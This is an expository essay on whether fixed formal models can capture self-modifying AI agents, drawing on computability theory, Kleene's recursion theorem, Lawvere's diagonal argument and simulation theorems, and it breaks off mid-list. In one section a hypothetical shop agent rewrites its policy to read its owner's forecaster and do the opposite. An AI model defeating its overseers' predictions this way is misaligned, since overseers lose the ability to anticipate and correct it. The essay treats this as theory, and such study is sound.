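# Can a fixed formal model fully capture a self-modifying AI agent?

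## What the question asks, and the computing ideas it needs

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that acts on its surroundings and can also change its own code, architecture, way of learning and even its objective. A formal model is an exact description of a system, consisting of rules, variables and a starting state. People usually write such a model before the system runs and don't change it afterward. If next year's agent will follow rules that nobody has written yet, it is unclear how a model finished today could cover it. Computer scientists, logicians and theoretical biologists have given opposite answers, and much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "capture".

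### A small agent that can edit itself

Suppose a hardware shop uses an agent to order screws, and the agent consists of three text files. The policy file contains the rule for ordering, the objective file contains the rule for scoring a week, and the updater file contains the rule for changing all three files, including itself. The files are run by an interpreter, a program that reads other programs as data and carries them out. In this example, the agent cannot change the interpreter.

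| File | Text on the first day | Text after one edit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | When fewer than 20 boxes remain, order 50. | When fewer than **30** boxes remain, order 50. |
| Objective | Each week, subtract 1 point for every customer who leaves without screws and 0.1 for every box on the shelf on Saturday night. | The same, with **0.3** for every box. |
| Updater | Each Sunday, draft one edit to any of the three files. Replay the past week's sales with the edit in place. Keep the edit unless the score falls. | The same, with the past **eight weeks'** sales. |

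Suppose the shop ran out last week and four customers left with nothing, which took 4 points off the score. With the threshold at 30, the delivery would have come in time, but 15 extra boxes would have been on the shelf on Saturday, taking off 1.5 points. The score rises by 2.5 points, so the policy edit stays.

The updater accepts edits to the objective and to itself more easily than edits to the policy. Replaying a week of sales runs only the policy, and the old objective is used to score the result, so these edits don't change the score. The updater keeps any edit that doesn't lower it. The effects come later. If the agent had tripled the shelf penalty a week earlier, those 15 boxes would have lowered the score by 4.5 points, more than the 4 points saved, and the updater would have rejected the new threshold. The agent can also change more than numbers. It could add a line to the policy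 about the weather forecast, which no file mentioned on the first day.

### Five things "capture" can mean

A fixed description of this agent is a model that someone writes once and does not revise while the agent runs. The shop's owner might want any of five things from it.

She might want it to produce every step the agent takes, given the inputs. This is capture by generation. A second computer with the same interpreter, the same first-day files and the same sales figures would place the same orders and make the same edits on the same Sundays. (If the updater drafts its edits with random numbers, those count as inputs too.)

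Capture by decision requires more, namely a fixed procedure that always halts and answers every question of a given kind about the agent's behaviour. For example, the owner may want to know whether the threshold will ever pass 1,000. Even if she knew all future sales, running the copy forward would answer her question only if the threshold did pass 1,000. Otherwise the copy would keep running without ever showing that the answer is no.

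Capture by listing requires the description to name in advance every variable and kind of state the agent could come to have. The reorder threshold is easy to list, but the weather forecast is harder. One could reply that "any finite text" covers every future policy file, but whether such a general entry counts as a listing is part of the dispute.

In capture by structure, the parts of the model cause one another in the same pattern as the parts of the agent. A printed table of every order the agent ever places would match its behaviour perfectly but contain nothing that does the updater's job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives an example of how easily states can match without a causal match. A rock in the morning sun warms one degree at a time. If we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock matches a device that flips between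 two states. But the sun, not the rock's previous temperature, causes each new temperature. Philosophers who require a causal match therefore deny that the rock carries out the device's computation.

The last kind of capture is from within, where the agent holds a complete model of itself that it can use and trust. The shop agent would consult this model on a Sunday before adopting an edit. The model has to fit inside the agent and describe itself along with the rest of the agent.

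People who seem to disagree about self-modifying agents are often answering different ones of these five questions. One person may say that a fixed model can capture an agent because the agent is a program, while another says that it can't because of the halting problem. Both can be right, because the first is talking about generation and the second about decision.

### Programs, and questions about programs

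The theory behind these remarks began with a question in logic: is there a mechanical method for telling whether any given formula is provable? Proving that there is none requires an exact definition of a mechanical method, which logicians also call an "effective" method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) says that an effective method has a finite number of exact instructions and reaches its result in finitely many steps. A person could carry it out with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity.

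In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) replaced this person with an abstract machine. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its current state and the scanned symbol determine what it prints or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. One of Turing's first examples uses four states to print 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. In state one it prints 0 and moves right; in state two it moves right again; in state three it prints 1 and moves right; in state four it moves right and returns to state one.

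Turing then converted each machine's table of instructions into a single whole number by coding its symbols as digits. The four-state machine becomes a number of 47 digits. Adding a line to the table that the machine never uses gives a longer number, but the machine still prints exactly the same thing. So each number determines a single behaviour, which many other numbers also produce. This difference between a program's text and what the program does comes up repeatedly in arguments about self-modification.

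In modern notation, program number $p$ computes the function $\varphi_p$. The function is *partial*, which means that the program may run forever on some inputs and return nothing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats AI agents this way. A trained model together with its code is a finite string of bits, and hence a number $p$. The agent's action on input $x$ is $\varphi_p(x)$, and a proposed self-modification is another number, $q$. For the shop agent, $p$ encodes its first-day files and interpreter, and $q$ encodes the package after Sunday's edit.

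Turing also showed that one machine can do the work of all the others. Write the description of any machine at the start of its tape, and this universal machine computes the same sequence as the machine described. Rules that were built into one device have become text that another device reads, which is how the shop's interpreter treats the three files. Ordinary computers are universal too, except that their memory runs out. (A program can even work with its own complete text, by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene.)

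A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if a single program answers every instance of it correctly and always halts. "Does the policy file contain the number 20?" is decidable because a program can read the file and check. The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (Ord, 2024) states it as a function that returns 1 if the program eventually halts on that input and 0 otherwise. No Turing machine computes this function. Martin Davis formulated the halting problem in the early 1950s, though it is often named after Turing, whose 1936 result concerned whether a machine goes on printing digits forever.

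The halting theorem rules out a single procedure that correctly decides whether any given program halts, though many programs obviously halt and many others obviously don't. The theorem also concerns machines with unlimited memory. A closed computer with finite memory must eventually halt or return to an earlier state, so in principle one could run it until one of these happens. In practice this could take far too long, since even a kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states. Rice's theorem extends the limit from halting to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

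In logic, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as, roughly, a set of axioms with rules of inference that generate theorems from them. There must also be an effective method for telling whether any given statement is an axiom. A computer can therefore check a proof in such a system line by line, which makes formal systems attractive to anyone who wants an agent to prove an edit safe before adopting it.

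### What a clerk can compute and what nature can do

The Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing advanced independently in the 1930s, holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The main evidence is that several very different definitions of computability define the same functions. Turing did not think the thesis could be proved mathematically, and he described a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition".

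The Church–Turing thesis is about what a clerk can work out by rote. People often cite it for a much stronger claim, that every physical process is computable, but neither Church's arguments nor Turing's support that. Ord distinguishes the original thesis, which is conceptual, from the physical one, which is empirical and would be true under some laws of physics and false under others. For example, a machine that performs each step in half the time of the step before is logically possible, though it may be physically impossible. It would complete infinitely many steps in twice the time of its first. To find out whether a program halts, it would write 0 in an answer square, run the program, and change the 0 to 1 if the program stopped. At the end of that time, the square would hold the right answer.

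Copeland and Shagrir's *Physical Computability Theses* distinguishes modest, bold and super-bold versions of the physical claim. The modest version covers only physical systems that compute. On the bold version, a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy, and whether this is true remains open. The super-bold version adds that a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of a system's behaviour. A universal Turing machine is a counterexample, at least if it counts as a physical system, because another machine can reproduce its every step but no algorithm determines for every input whether it halts. The shop agent can likewise be simulated step by step, even though some questions about its behaviour are undecidable.

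In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) criticize cognitive science for tacitly treating the Church–Turing thesis as a limit on cognition, and suggest that life and mind may not be fully bound by it. They are right that something isn't a computer just because a program can model it. But for an agent that runs as ordinary software, the physical Church–Turing thesis matters little for the program itself. It matters for whatever the program is connected to, and for living organisms, which some of the views below use as a template.

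### What an agent changes when it changes itself

"Self-modification" ranges from adjusting a number to replacing a goal. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, sorts these cases by separating three components of a system at time $t$: its functional rules $\Phi_t$, the mechanisms $M_t$ that modify those rules, and the criteria $N_t$ for deciding which modifications to keep. Together they form the system's organisation, $\mathcal{O}_t$. A function $F$ takes the system's state, organisation and environment at one moment and returns its state and organisation at the next.

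Everything in the organisation may change here, but $F$ has no time index, so even a formula for thorough self-modification contains a fixed law.

Koch distinguishes four regimes by the deepest component a change reaches. When the shop agent orders 50 boxes, it acts and modifies nothing. Raising the reorder threshold changes a low-level rule. Rewriting the updater changes a control rule or mechanism, which Koch calls structural modification. Rewriting the objective changes the criterion of evaluation, and Koch knows of no uncontroversial case of this in an artificial system. He treats the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025 that rewrites its own code, as structural because the standards that select its rewrites come from outside it.

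The depth of a modification is independent of whether the agent understands what it is doing. If the updater drafts its edits by changing numbers at random, the modification is blind, however deep it goes. Koch calls a change reflexive when the agent's representation of itself guides it. For example, the agent might read its own updater, work out that one week of sales is too little to judge by, and lengthen the replay for that reason. An agent might also have a self-representation that guides no changes, such as an accurate report on its own updater that nothing ever consults.

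Whether any of this is *self*-modification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the owner runs the updater on her laptop and copies the results across, the ordering program is modified from outside. If the laptop counts as part of the system, the same edit is self-modification. Koch's rule is to state the boundary and keep it fixed throughout the argument.

### Five views

Five views of the matter have serious defenders.

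- One fixed interpreter describes every self-rewriting program, because a revision, even of the part that does the revising, never takes the program beyond what that interpreter can compute; Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, works out a recent version.
- A complete description of an agent still leaves questions that no procedure can answer, and for Moser and colleagues one of them is whether a proposed rewrite is a real improvement.
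- An agent cannot certify its own rewriting within one fixed proof system, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2013) statement, a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.
- Self-producing organisation lies beyond computation, according to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that an organism makes from within everything in it that does any making (he called this closure to efficient causation) and that no computable model can do the same.
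- New components and new uses for old ones defeat any list that someone draws up in advance, a position that George Kampis built on what he called component-systems, which produce new kinds of parts that then change how the older parts act.

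## How self-reference works, and what a system can know about itself

A program can contain everything it needs to write out its own text in full, and the theory behind such programs dates from the 1930s. An agent's complete model of itself therefore doesn't need to contain an endless series of smaller models, each inside the last. Some self-reference does lead to contradiction, as in the sentence "this sentence is false", but a program can refer to its own text without contradiction. The limits are on what it can work out from that text.

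### A program that prints its own text

Suppose a program has to print its own text without opening its own file. Typing the text between quotation marks after a `print` command fails, because the program is then longer than the text between the marks, and adding what is missing makes it longer again. The way out is to write a text down once and use it twice, as this English instruction does:

> Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

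Anyone who obeys the instruction produces the instruction. In the programming language Python, the same idea takes two lines:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name `s`. In that text, `%r` marks a hole, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` for a single percent sign. The second line fills the hole with the same stored text in quotation marks and prints the result. The output is therefore `s = `, the quoted text, a line break, and `print(s % s)`, which matches the program character for character. This avoids endless nesting because the stored text has a hole where a copy of itself would go, and the program fills the hole only when it runs.

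### Kleene's recursion theorem

The same device gives a program access to its own text for any purpose. Stephen Kleene published the general theorem in 1938, and Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, recalls that the proof took only two lines. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, states the theorem for any program $A$ that takes a program text and an ordinary input $w$. There is a program $R$ that, given $w$ alone, behaves as $A$ would if $A$ received $R$'s own text along with $w$. $R$ first produces its own text, much as the Python program does, rather than starting with it in memory. A programmer can therefore use "my own text" in any algorithm. One of Fenner's examples is a program that accepts its own text as input and rejects everything else.

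Logicians often use an equivalent form, due to Hartley Rogers. For every total computable function $f$ there is a number $e$ such that

$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}.$$

"Total" means that $f$ returns an answer for every input. For self-modification, $f$ can be an editor that takes the number of a program and returns the number of the edited program. The theorem then implies that every such editor leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged, though it may change that program's text. The program may be useless, for example one that runs forever on every input. Higuchi (2025) points out in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that the editor that adds 1 to every program's number changes every text, but some program $e$ still computes the same function as program $e+1$.

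The proof again uses one thing twice, here a number $x$ as both a program and its input. For any $x$, let $q(x)$ be the number of a program that first runs program $x$ on the number $x$ and then, if this produces a number $v$, runs program $v$ on whatever input it was given. We can always write this program down, even if running it would never end, so $q$ is total. Now let $b$ be the number of a program that computes $f(q(x))$ from $x$, and set $e = q(b)$. Program $e$ first runs program $b$ on the number $b$, which gives $f(q(b)) = f(e)$. It then runs program $f(e)$ on the input $e$ was given, so program $e$ does whatever program $f(e)$ does.

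### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could build another like itself, which takes more than printing symbols. His lectures of December 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), start from an apparent contradiction. Living things reproduce, and some lines of descent have become more complex over time. But a machine that builds another seems to need both a full description of the product and the rules for assembling it, so it ought to be more complex than anything it makes.

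Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among loose parts, with a chain of rigid pieces for a tape. Let $d(X)$ be the tape that describes a machine $X$. Unit $A$ reads $d(X)$ and builds $X$, using up the tape. Unit $B$ turns any tape into two copies of it. Unit $C$ controls the other two. It makes $B$ copy the tape and $A$ build $X$ from one of the copies, then attaches the other copy to $X$ and releases the pair. Whatever $X$ is, the result is $X$ together with $d(X)$. If $X$ is the machine $A+B+C$ itself, the result is a new $A+B+C$ with its own description attached.

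"This is not a vicious circle," von Neumann said, because he had defined all three units for an arbitrary $X$ before he chose this particular $X$. The tape serves once as instructions, when $A$ builds from it, and once as data, when $B$ copies it without interpreting it. Similarly, the stored text in the Python program is both the template with the hole and the text that goes into the hole. The order of building and copying doesn't matter much. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes a version that builds first.

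The design also allows for change, because the machine can carry a unit $D$ that plays no part in reproduction but is included in the description. If an accident alters the part of the tape that describes $D$, the offspring has a different unit $D'$ and passes it on. If the accident alters the description of $A$, $B$ or $C$, the next generation will probably be sterile. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum size can make only things simpler than themselves, while larger machines can make more complicated ones.

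In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) argue that conventional mathematics and computing struggle to model self-referential systems without paradox, and that mathematicians have dealt with the paradoxes by banning self-reference. This is too strong, because Kleene's theorem is conventional mathematics and lets a program refer to the whole of itself. But they make a good point about time, which they think turns a paradoxical loop into a process. Von Neumann's machine, for example, copies its description, then builds a new machine from it, then releases that machine, without ever having to contain a finished copy of itself.

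### The diagonal argument

A method for predicting what programs do fails if a program can apply it to itself and then do the opposite. Suppose a program $H$ solved the halting problem, so that $H(e,x)$ is 1 if program $e$ halts on input $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then one could write a program that, on input $n$, computes $H(n,n)$, halts if the result is 0, and loops forever if the result is 1.

This program also has a number, say $p$. Suppose we run it on the input $p$. If $H(p,p)=0$, which means that the program will run forever, it stops. If $H(p,p)=1$, which means that it will stop, it runs forever. $H$ is wrong in both cases. A programmer can carry out every other step in the construction, so $H$ cannot exist.

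The name "diagonal" comes from a table with a row for each program and a column for each input. On input $n$, the new program looks up the entry where row $n$ meets column $n$ and does the opposite, so it differs from every row in at least one place.

Higuchi traces the contradiction to $H$'s guarantee of an answer, not to the use of a universal interpreter. If the new program merely ran program $n$ on $n$ and waited for it to finish before doing the opposite, it would run forever whenever program $n$ did, and there would be no contradiction. An agent can therefore safely contain an interpreter for its own language, but not a general halting tester.

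### One argument behind four theorems

In 1969 the mathematician William Lawvere found a common form for this argument and several older ones. Take a table whose rows and columns both carry labels from a set $A$, with entries $E(a,x)$ from a set $B$. Suppose that every function from $A$ to $B$ appears as one of the rows. Pick any function $g$ from $B$ to $B$, and apply it to the entries on the diagonal, which gives the function $h(x)=g(E(x,x))$. By assumption $h$ is itself a row, say row $a$. At column $a$ this means

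$$E(a,a) = h(a) = g(E(a,a)),$$

so $g$ leaves the value $E(a,a)$ unchanged. In other words, $g$ has a fixed point. Read backwards, the argument is a proof of impossibility: if some $g$ changes every value, as swapping 0 and 1 does, then at least one function is missing from the table.

Lawvere's theorem itself is about categories, which are collections of objects with maps between them that one can compose. The category must have finite products, meaning that one can form pairs, and that there is a one-point object $1$. A "point" of $A$ is a map from $1$ to $A$. The hypothesis is that a map $E: A\times A\to B$ is *weakly point-surjective*: for every map $h:A\to B$ there is a point $a$ of $A$ such that, for all points $x$ of $A$,

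$$E\circ\langle a,x\rangle = h\circ x.$$

The same $a$ has to work for every $x$. The conclusion is that every map $g:B\to B$ has a point $b$ with $g\circ b=b$. Lawvere assumed a richer kind of category, but *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) notes that finite products are enough. Roberts's *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (2021) weakens the requirements further.

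Higuchi shows that, for ordinary sets with all functions allowed, the hypothesis holds only if $A$ is nonempty and $B$ has exactly one element. So for sets, the theorem is mainly useful for showing that tables are incomplete. In a category that admits only some functions, a complete table can exist even when $B$ has many elements.

| Argument | Entry in row $a$, column $x$ | Result of reversing the diagonal |
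|---|---|---|
| Cantor | Whether $x$ belongs to the subset that goes with $a$ | No way of assigning subsets to the elements of a set reaches every subset. |
| Turing | Whether program $a$ halts on input $x$ | No program decides halting. |
| Tarski | Whether formula $a$ is true of the number $x$ | A consistent theory of arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own sentences. |
| Gödel | Whether the theory proves formula $a$ of the number $x$ | Some sentence is provably equivalent to the statement that the theory doesn't prove it. |

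In the last two rows, numbers serve as codes for formulas, so a formula can be about its own code. Gödel's case differs from the others because the reversal produces a sentence instead of a contradiction. To get incompleteness, Higuchi first assumes that the theory is consistent, which implies that it cannot prove Gödel's sentence. To show that it cannot disprove the sentence either, Higuchi also assumes that the theory proves no false statements of a certain simple form, roughly "there is a number with this checkable property". Gödel's second theorem, about a theory's own consistency, needs further argument.

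Fenner gives a version of Gödel's theorem for programmers. A program obtains its own text, searches through all possible proofs in a formal system for a proof that it will run forever, and stops if it finds one. If the system proves only true statements, the program never finds such a proof. It therefore runs forever, but the system cannot prove that it does.

*A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (Yanofsky, 2003) concludes that the apparent paradoxes are really limitations, and that ignoring those limitations leads to inconsistency.

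### An agent that defies its own forecast

Suppose the shop's owner installs a forecaster that predicts each Sunday whether the agent will order screws on Monday, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The agent then edits its policy file so that it looks up the forecast and does the opposite. Every forecast is now wrong, whatever method the forecaster uses. Running an exact copy of the agent to produce the forecast doesn't help, because the copy needs the same inputs as the agent, and one of those inputs is the forecast itself.

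Let $g$ be the rule that maps the announced forecast to the agent's action. A forecast $b$ is correct only if $g(b)=b$, so the forecaster needs a fixed point of $g$. For the contrary agent, $g$ swaps 0 and 1, so it has no fixed point. For an agent that ignores the forecast, $g$ has one fixed point. For an agent that always takes the forecasted action, $g$ has two, so the forecaster can control the agent by choosing which forecast to announce. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this danger.

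*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a theorem about laboratory equipment. The theorem covers any deterministic predictor that always finishes by a stated deadline. If the equipment can run the predictor on a description of the current experiment and use the answer to choose a setting that affects the result of the same run, then there is an experiment on which the predictor is wrong. That experiment's controller obtains its own description by Kleene's theorem, runs the predictor on it, and makes the equipment record the opposite of the predicted bit.

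A proposed optical version sends a single photon through an interferometer towards one of two detectors. The controller sets the phase so that the photon reaches the detector the predictor didn't name. This doesn't depend on quantum uncertainty, and a classical computer could do the same. Adding random numbers to the predictor doesn't make its forecast correct, because the controller sets the phase only after the forecast is made.

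The argument depends on the forecast reaching the agent in time. Wani and colleagues therefore recommend controllers that prevent a description of the current run from influencing any setting that can affect that run's result. The equipment can still log the forecast or use it to adjust later runs. A predictor that fails on an experiment designed to contradict its forecast may still be right about nearly all ordinary experiments.

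A forecast by somebody else can also stay correct if it is kept secret. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) imagines Alice predicting what Bob will do. She can seal her prediction in an envelope until Bob has acted, or send it encrypted and withhold the key. But if Bob knows Alice's method and has time to run it, he can work out her forecast himself and defy it.

*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) constructs a program of this kind and concludes that in general no algorithm can predict how an agent will behave. This is correct if it means that no single algorithm correctly predicts every agent, but it doesn't make any particular agent unpredictable. Someone with a faster computer could run Bob's whole program, including his calculation of Alice's forecast, and see what he does.

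In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert proved limits on prediction that hold whatever the laws of physics are. His *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) states that they hold even in a universe with finitely many states, or for a predictor more powerful than any Turing machine. Every predicting device gets something wrong, but a second device may be able to predict that same thing correctly.

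### What a physical system can find out about itself

The forecast argument requires an agent that reacts to forecasts. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) argues for a limit on physical systems in general. It assumes that a finite system and its finite environment interact weakly, so that most of what is inside each has no direct part in the interaction. It also assumes that the two are *separable*, which in quantum mechanics means they are not entangled. All information between them then has to cross a boundary that carries a limited number of bits.

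A measurement means something only relative to a standard, such as a metre stick, and a system that measures things must physically contain its standards. Physicists call such a standard a quantum reference frame. The theorem is that a system cannot use a reference frame $Q$ to determine how large $Q$ is, how many bits $Q$ reads, or the complete relation between $Q$'s inputs and outputs. It also cannot use $Q$ to determine these things about its other reference frames, and one component of the system cannot determine them about another.

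The proof is mostly a counting argument. $Q$ needs more parts to process the bits it reads than those bits could describe, so it never reads enough to count its own parts. For classical systems, Fields and colleagues cite Moore's older theorem that no finite series of input and output tests can establish what a black box computes. They also derive the corollary that a system will receive some inputs its model cannot predict, and that adding another layer to monitor the others will not make the model complete.

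A system can still have and use a model of itself. The theorem rules out building a complete self-model from observation and testing it by observation. This doesn't conflict with Kleene's theorem, because a program that reconstructs its own text uses what the programmer built in and observes nothing. Similarly, a sensor that reads eight bits may be unable to discover that number by measuring, but its maker can store the number 8 in it.

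Fields and colleagues apply their result to self-editing software and conclude that the editing module cannot fully determine how a change affects another module, either before or after making it. They add that, by Rice's theorem, even having the program for $Q$ would not in general be enough to determine what $Q$ does. This obstacle is weaker than it may appear, because many particular programs are still easy to understand under Rice's theorem, as they are under the halting theorem. Their broader claim that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory" goes further than their result, since the shop agent's model of itself could be incomplete and still be right about when it will next order screws.

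### Having the code and knowing what it does

An agent can have a complete copy of its own code with little overhead. The shop agent can read its three files. A program with no access to its files can rebuild its own text as Kleene's theorem describes. In the construction by Wani and colleagues, the self-referring program is longer than the predictor inside it by at most a fixed amount, however long the predictor is.

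With its code in hand, the agent can also work out many of the consequences. To learn what it would do in its first million steps on given inputs, it can run a copy for a million steps, although there may be no quicker way to find out. (Whether it can trust a proof that it will behave well forever is a further question, on which Löb's theorem bears.)

But no procedure can work out all the consequences, even for a single agent. Suppose the shop agent's policy file can contain any program. A procedure that worked out all the consequences could then answer "would I ever finish Monday's order if my policy file contained program $x$?" for every $x$, which would solve the halting problem.

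Some of the missing answers would be useful to a self-modifying agent. For example, it could use a program that replaces any program with the shortest one that does the same job. Fenner proves that no program can do this in every case. If one could, applying it to all programs in turn would produce an endless list of shortest programs. A program $R$ could then obtain its own text, wait until the list reaches a program longer than $R$, and from then on behave exactly like that program. $R$ would do the same job and be shorter, so the program on the list would not be the shortest after all. The proof works only because $R$ can obtain its own text and measure its length.

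## The view that one fixed interpreter describes every self-rewriting program

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so a program can overwrite its own instructions just as it changes other data. The processor still repeats the same cycle of fetching the instruction at the current address, carrying it out, and going on to the next. A description of the processor and the memory's initial contents therefore still applies no matter how often the program changes itself. This is the basic argument that a fixed description can capture a self-modifying program by generating its behavior.

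Early computer designers assumed that programs would edit themselves. According to a note in *Message from Len Shustek re Stored Program*, a posting to a computing historians' mailing list, programs in the 1945 design for the EDVAC computer had to change themselves to repeat a loop, branch on a condition or step through a matrix. These programs could change only the addresses in their instructions, but later designs, including one by Turing in 1946, dropped this limit.

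### Two edits under one rule

The shop agent's state at the start of week $t$ consists of its three files and its sales records. One rule turns each week's state into the next:

> From Monday to Saturday, run the policy file and record the sales. On Sunday, run whatever the updater file contains at that moment, and save the resulting files.

On the first Sunday, the updater file still has its original text. The updater lengthens its own replay from one week to eight, and the agent keeps the edit because it doesn't change the score.

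On the second Sunday, the rule is the same but the updater file is different. The agent runs it and drafts an edit that raises the reorder threshold from 20 boxes to 30. Suppose the shop ran out in four of the past eight weeks and four customers left each time. Over those eight weeks, the higher threshold would have saved 16 points but lost 12 by leaving 15 extra boxes on the shelf every Saturday. The score rises by 4 points, so the agent keeps this edit too. The original updater would have replayed only the latest week. If no customer left that week, it would have calculated a loss of 1.5 points and rejected the same edit.

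The agent has changed how it judges edits, and its policy has changed as a result. The rule covers both Sundays because it refers to the updater file by its place in memory, not by its contents. The agent could also stop its Sunday revisions if the weekly schedule were in a fourth file. The fixed rule would then be just "carry out the next instruction", as it is for a processor.

### Self-modifying machines and ordinary ones

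A register machine is a simplified computer with an unlimited row of registers, each of which holds a whole number of any size. Its program is stored separately, where the machine cannot write. *Random-Access Stored-Program Machines, an Approach to Programming Languages* (Elgot and Robinson, 1982; first published in 1964) introduced a machine, called a RASP for short, that keeps its program in the registers as numbers that stand for instructions, so it can overwrite its program.

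Register machines and RASPs compute the same functions. One fixed register-machine program can imitate any RASP. It keeps the address of the RASP's current instruction in a spare register, looks up the number at that address, decodes it as one of a short list of instructions, carries out that instruction, and moves to the next address. When the RASP overwrites one of its own instructions, the fixed program stores a new number in a register. If it reaches that register later, it decodes the new number like any other.

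In the other direction, a RASP can simulate the register machine by storing a copy of its program and leaving most of it unchanged. The one complication is an instruction such as "add the number in the register whose address is in register 5". A RASP without this kind of instruction can compute the address and write it into its own next instruction, much as EDVAC's programs would have done.

Self-modification can still affect speed. For some functions, the fastest RASP programs have to modify themselves. But the fixed program that simulates them is slower by at most a constant factor.

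Reiter (1972), in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, studied what self-modification adds to a much weaker kind of program, a flowchart in which some boxes perform an operation and others test a condition. He added boxes that rewrite other boxes. For example, box 1 might contain "order screws" until a later box changes it to "wait". An ordinary flowchart can do the same thing with two copies of box 1, one for before the rewrite and one for after. Reiter proved that this method always works if the program can take only finitely many forms. One can therefore decide whether such a program halts, as with ordinary flowcharts.

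He then let the program create new boxes without limit. In his example, the program repeatedly tests a condition and adds another copy of operation $A$ to itself each time the condition is true. When the condition is false, it runs all the copies and stops, having performed $A$ exactly as many times as it made the test. No fixed flowchart of this kind can do that, because it would have to count without limit.

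Here the growing program serves as extra memory, which does not let a machine that already has unlimited memory compute any new functions. Reiter treats it as obvious that "no form of self-modification can enlarge the class of computable functions".

### Lu's simulation theorem

Lu applies the argument to a complete AI agent. The agent's whole changeable state is a finite package,

$$s = (p, h, m, d, r, v, i, \ell),$$

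whose entries are the solver that does the tasks, the software around it, its memory, its stored data, the trainer, the evaluator, the improver and a record of what has happened so far. If the solver is a neural network, $p$ contains its architecture and weights. The division into eight parts is only for convenience, since the proof needs nothing more than some finite encoding of everything that can change.

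The state then develops by a fixed rule:

$$s_{t+1} = T^A(s_t).$$

Here $A$ is an oracle, a fixed source of answers that the agent may consult. It must include anything the agent learns from teachers or sensors. $T$ must be computable by a machine with access to $A$, so if there is no outside source, $T$ is an ordinary computable function. For example, $T$ might run the current improver on the rest of the state. The result can include a new evaluator or improver, or even a new interpreter, which $T$ then runs as one more piece of text.

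Lu proves that a single machine with access to $A$ can carry out the whole process. Suppose the agent always halts and correctly answers every instance of some yes-or-no problem, perhaps after rewriting itself many times. Then a machine with access to $A$ could already solve that problem before the agent made any revisions. This holds however many revisions the agent makes, even if no limit on the number can be stated in advance. In the short proof, the machine computes the first state, applies $T$ repeatedly, and reads off the answer if the agent reaches a final state. Lu has checked this simulation in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

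No machine with access to $A$ can solve the halting problem for programs that may consult $A$, so no agent of this kind can revise itself into solving it. In particular, an agent that starts as an ordinary program with no oracle cannot turn itself into a general halting tester, however many times it improves the way it improves itself.

The theorem works because the procedure the agent uses to pick its programs is also part of the state and also runs under $T$. It isn't enough that every program the agent could write is computable. For any single instance of the halting problem, one of two trivial programs is correct, either the one that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no". An agent that always picked the right one would solve the halting problem using only trivial programs. The theorem would not apply if someone outside the agent picked its programs by a rule that no machine with access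 to $A$ could follow.

### Why this puts no ceiling on improvement

The theorem doesn't cover time or memory. Two programs that produce the same schedules for the shop's deliveries compute the same function, even if one takes a second and the other takes a million years. An agent can therefore improve greatly without solving any problem that was previously uncomputable.

Lu gives the example of an agent with a slow but correct method for some problem. The agent works through the possible inputs in order and stores each answer in a table, which it consults when an input recurs. The range of inputs it can answer quickly grows forever, but the slow method could have answered all of them from the start.

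Lu also measured a gain of this kind in a small experiment. Each input had 12 yes-or-no features. A hidden rule gave the answer 1 if an odd number of features in a certain subset were present, and 0 otherwise. An agent had to find the rule by asking a teacher for the answers to particular inputs. It could revise its list of questions by trying 64 random edits at a time and keeping those that did better on a sample of inputs. Halfway through, Lu changed which inputs were common.

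Each agent's score was the share of inputs it could already answer with certainty, weighted by how common they were and averaged over its questioning. After the change, agents that kept revising their lists averaged 50%, while agents with frozen lists averaged 9%. But a fixed procedure that chose each question afresh from the current sample averaged 53% and used far less computation.

The theorem also does not imply that improvement will be large or fast. The class of computable functions contains every useful program, but an agent may never find the ones it needs.

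### Matching a self-modifying algorithm step for step

A universal machine may need thousands of small steps to imitate one step of the agent, and the agent's state appears in it only in code. One might want a fixed model that matches the agent more closely. The logician Yuri Gurevich developed models of this kind for ordinary algorithms. In *Sequential Abstract-State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms* (2000), he defined a sequential algorithm by three postulates:

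1. The algorithm has a set of states, some of which are initial states, and moves from one state to the next in separate steps.
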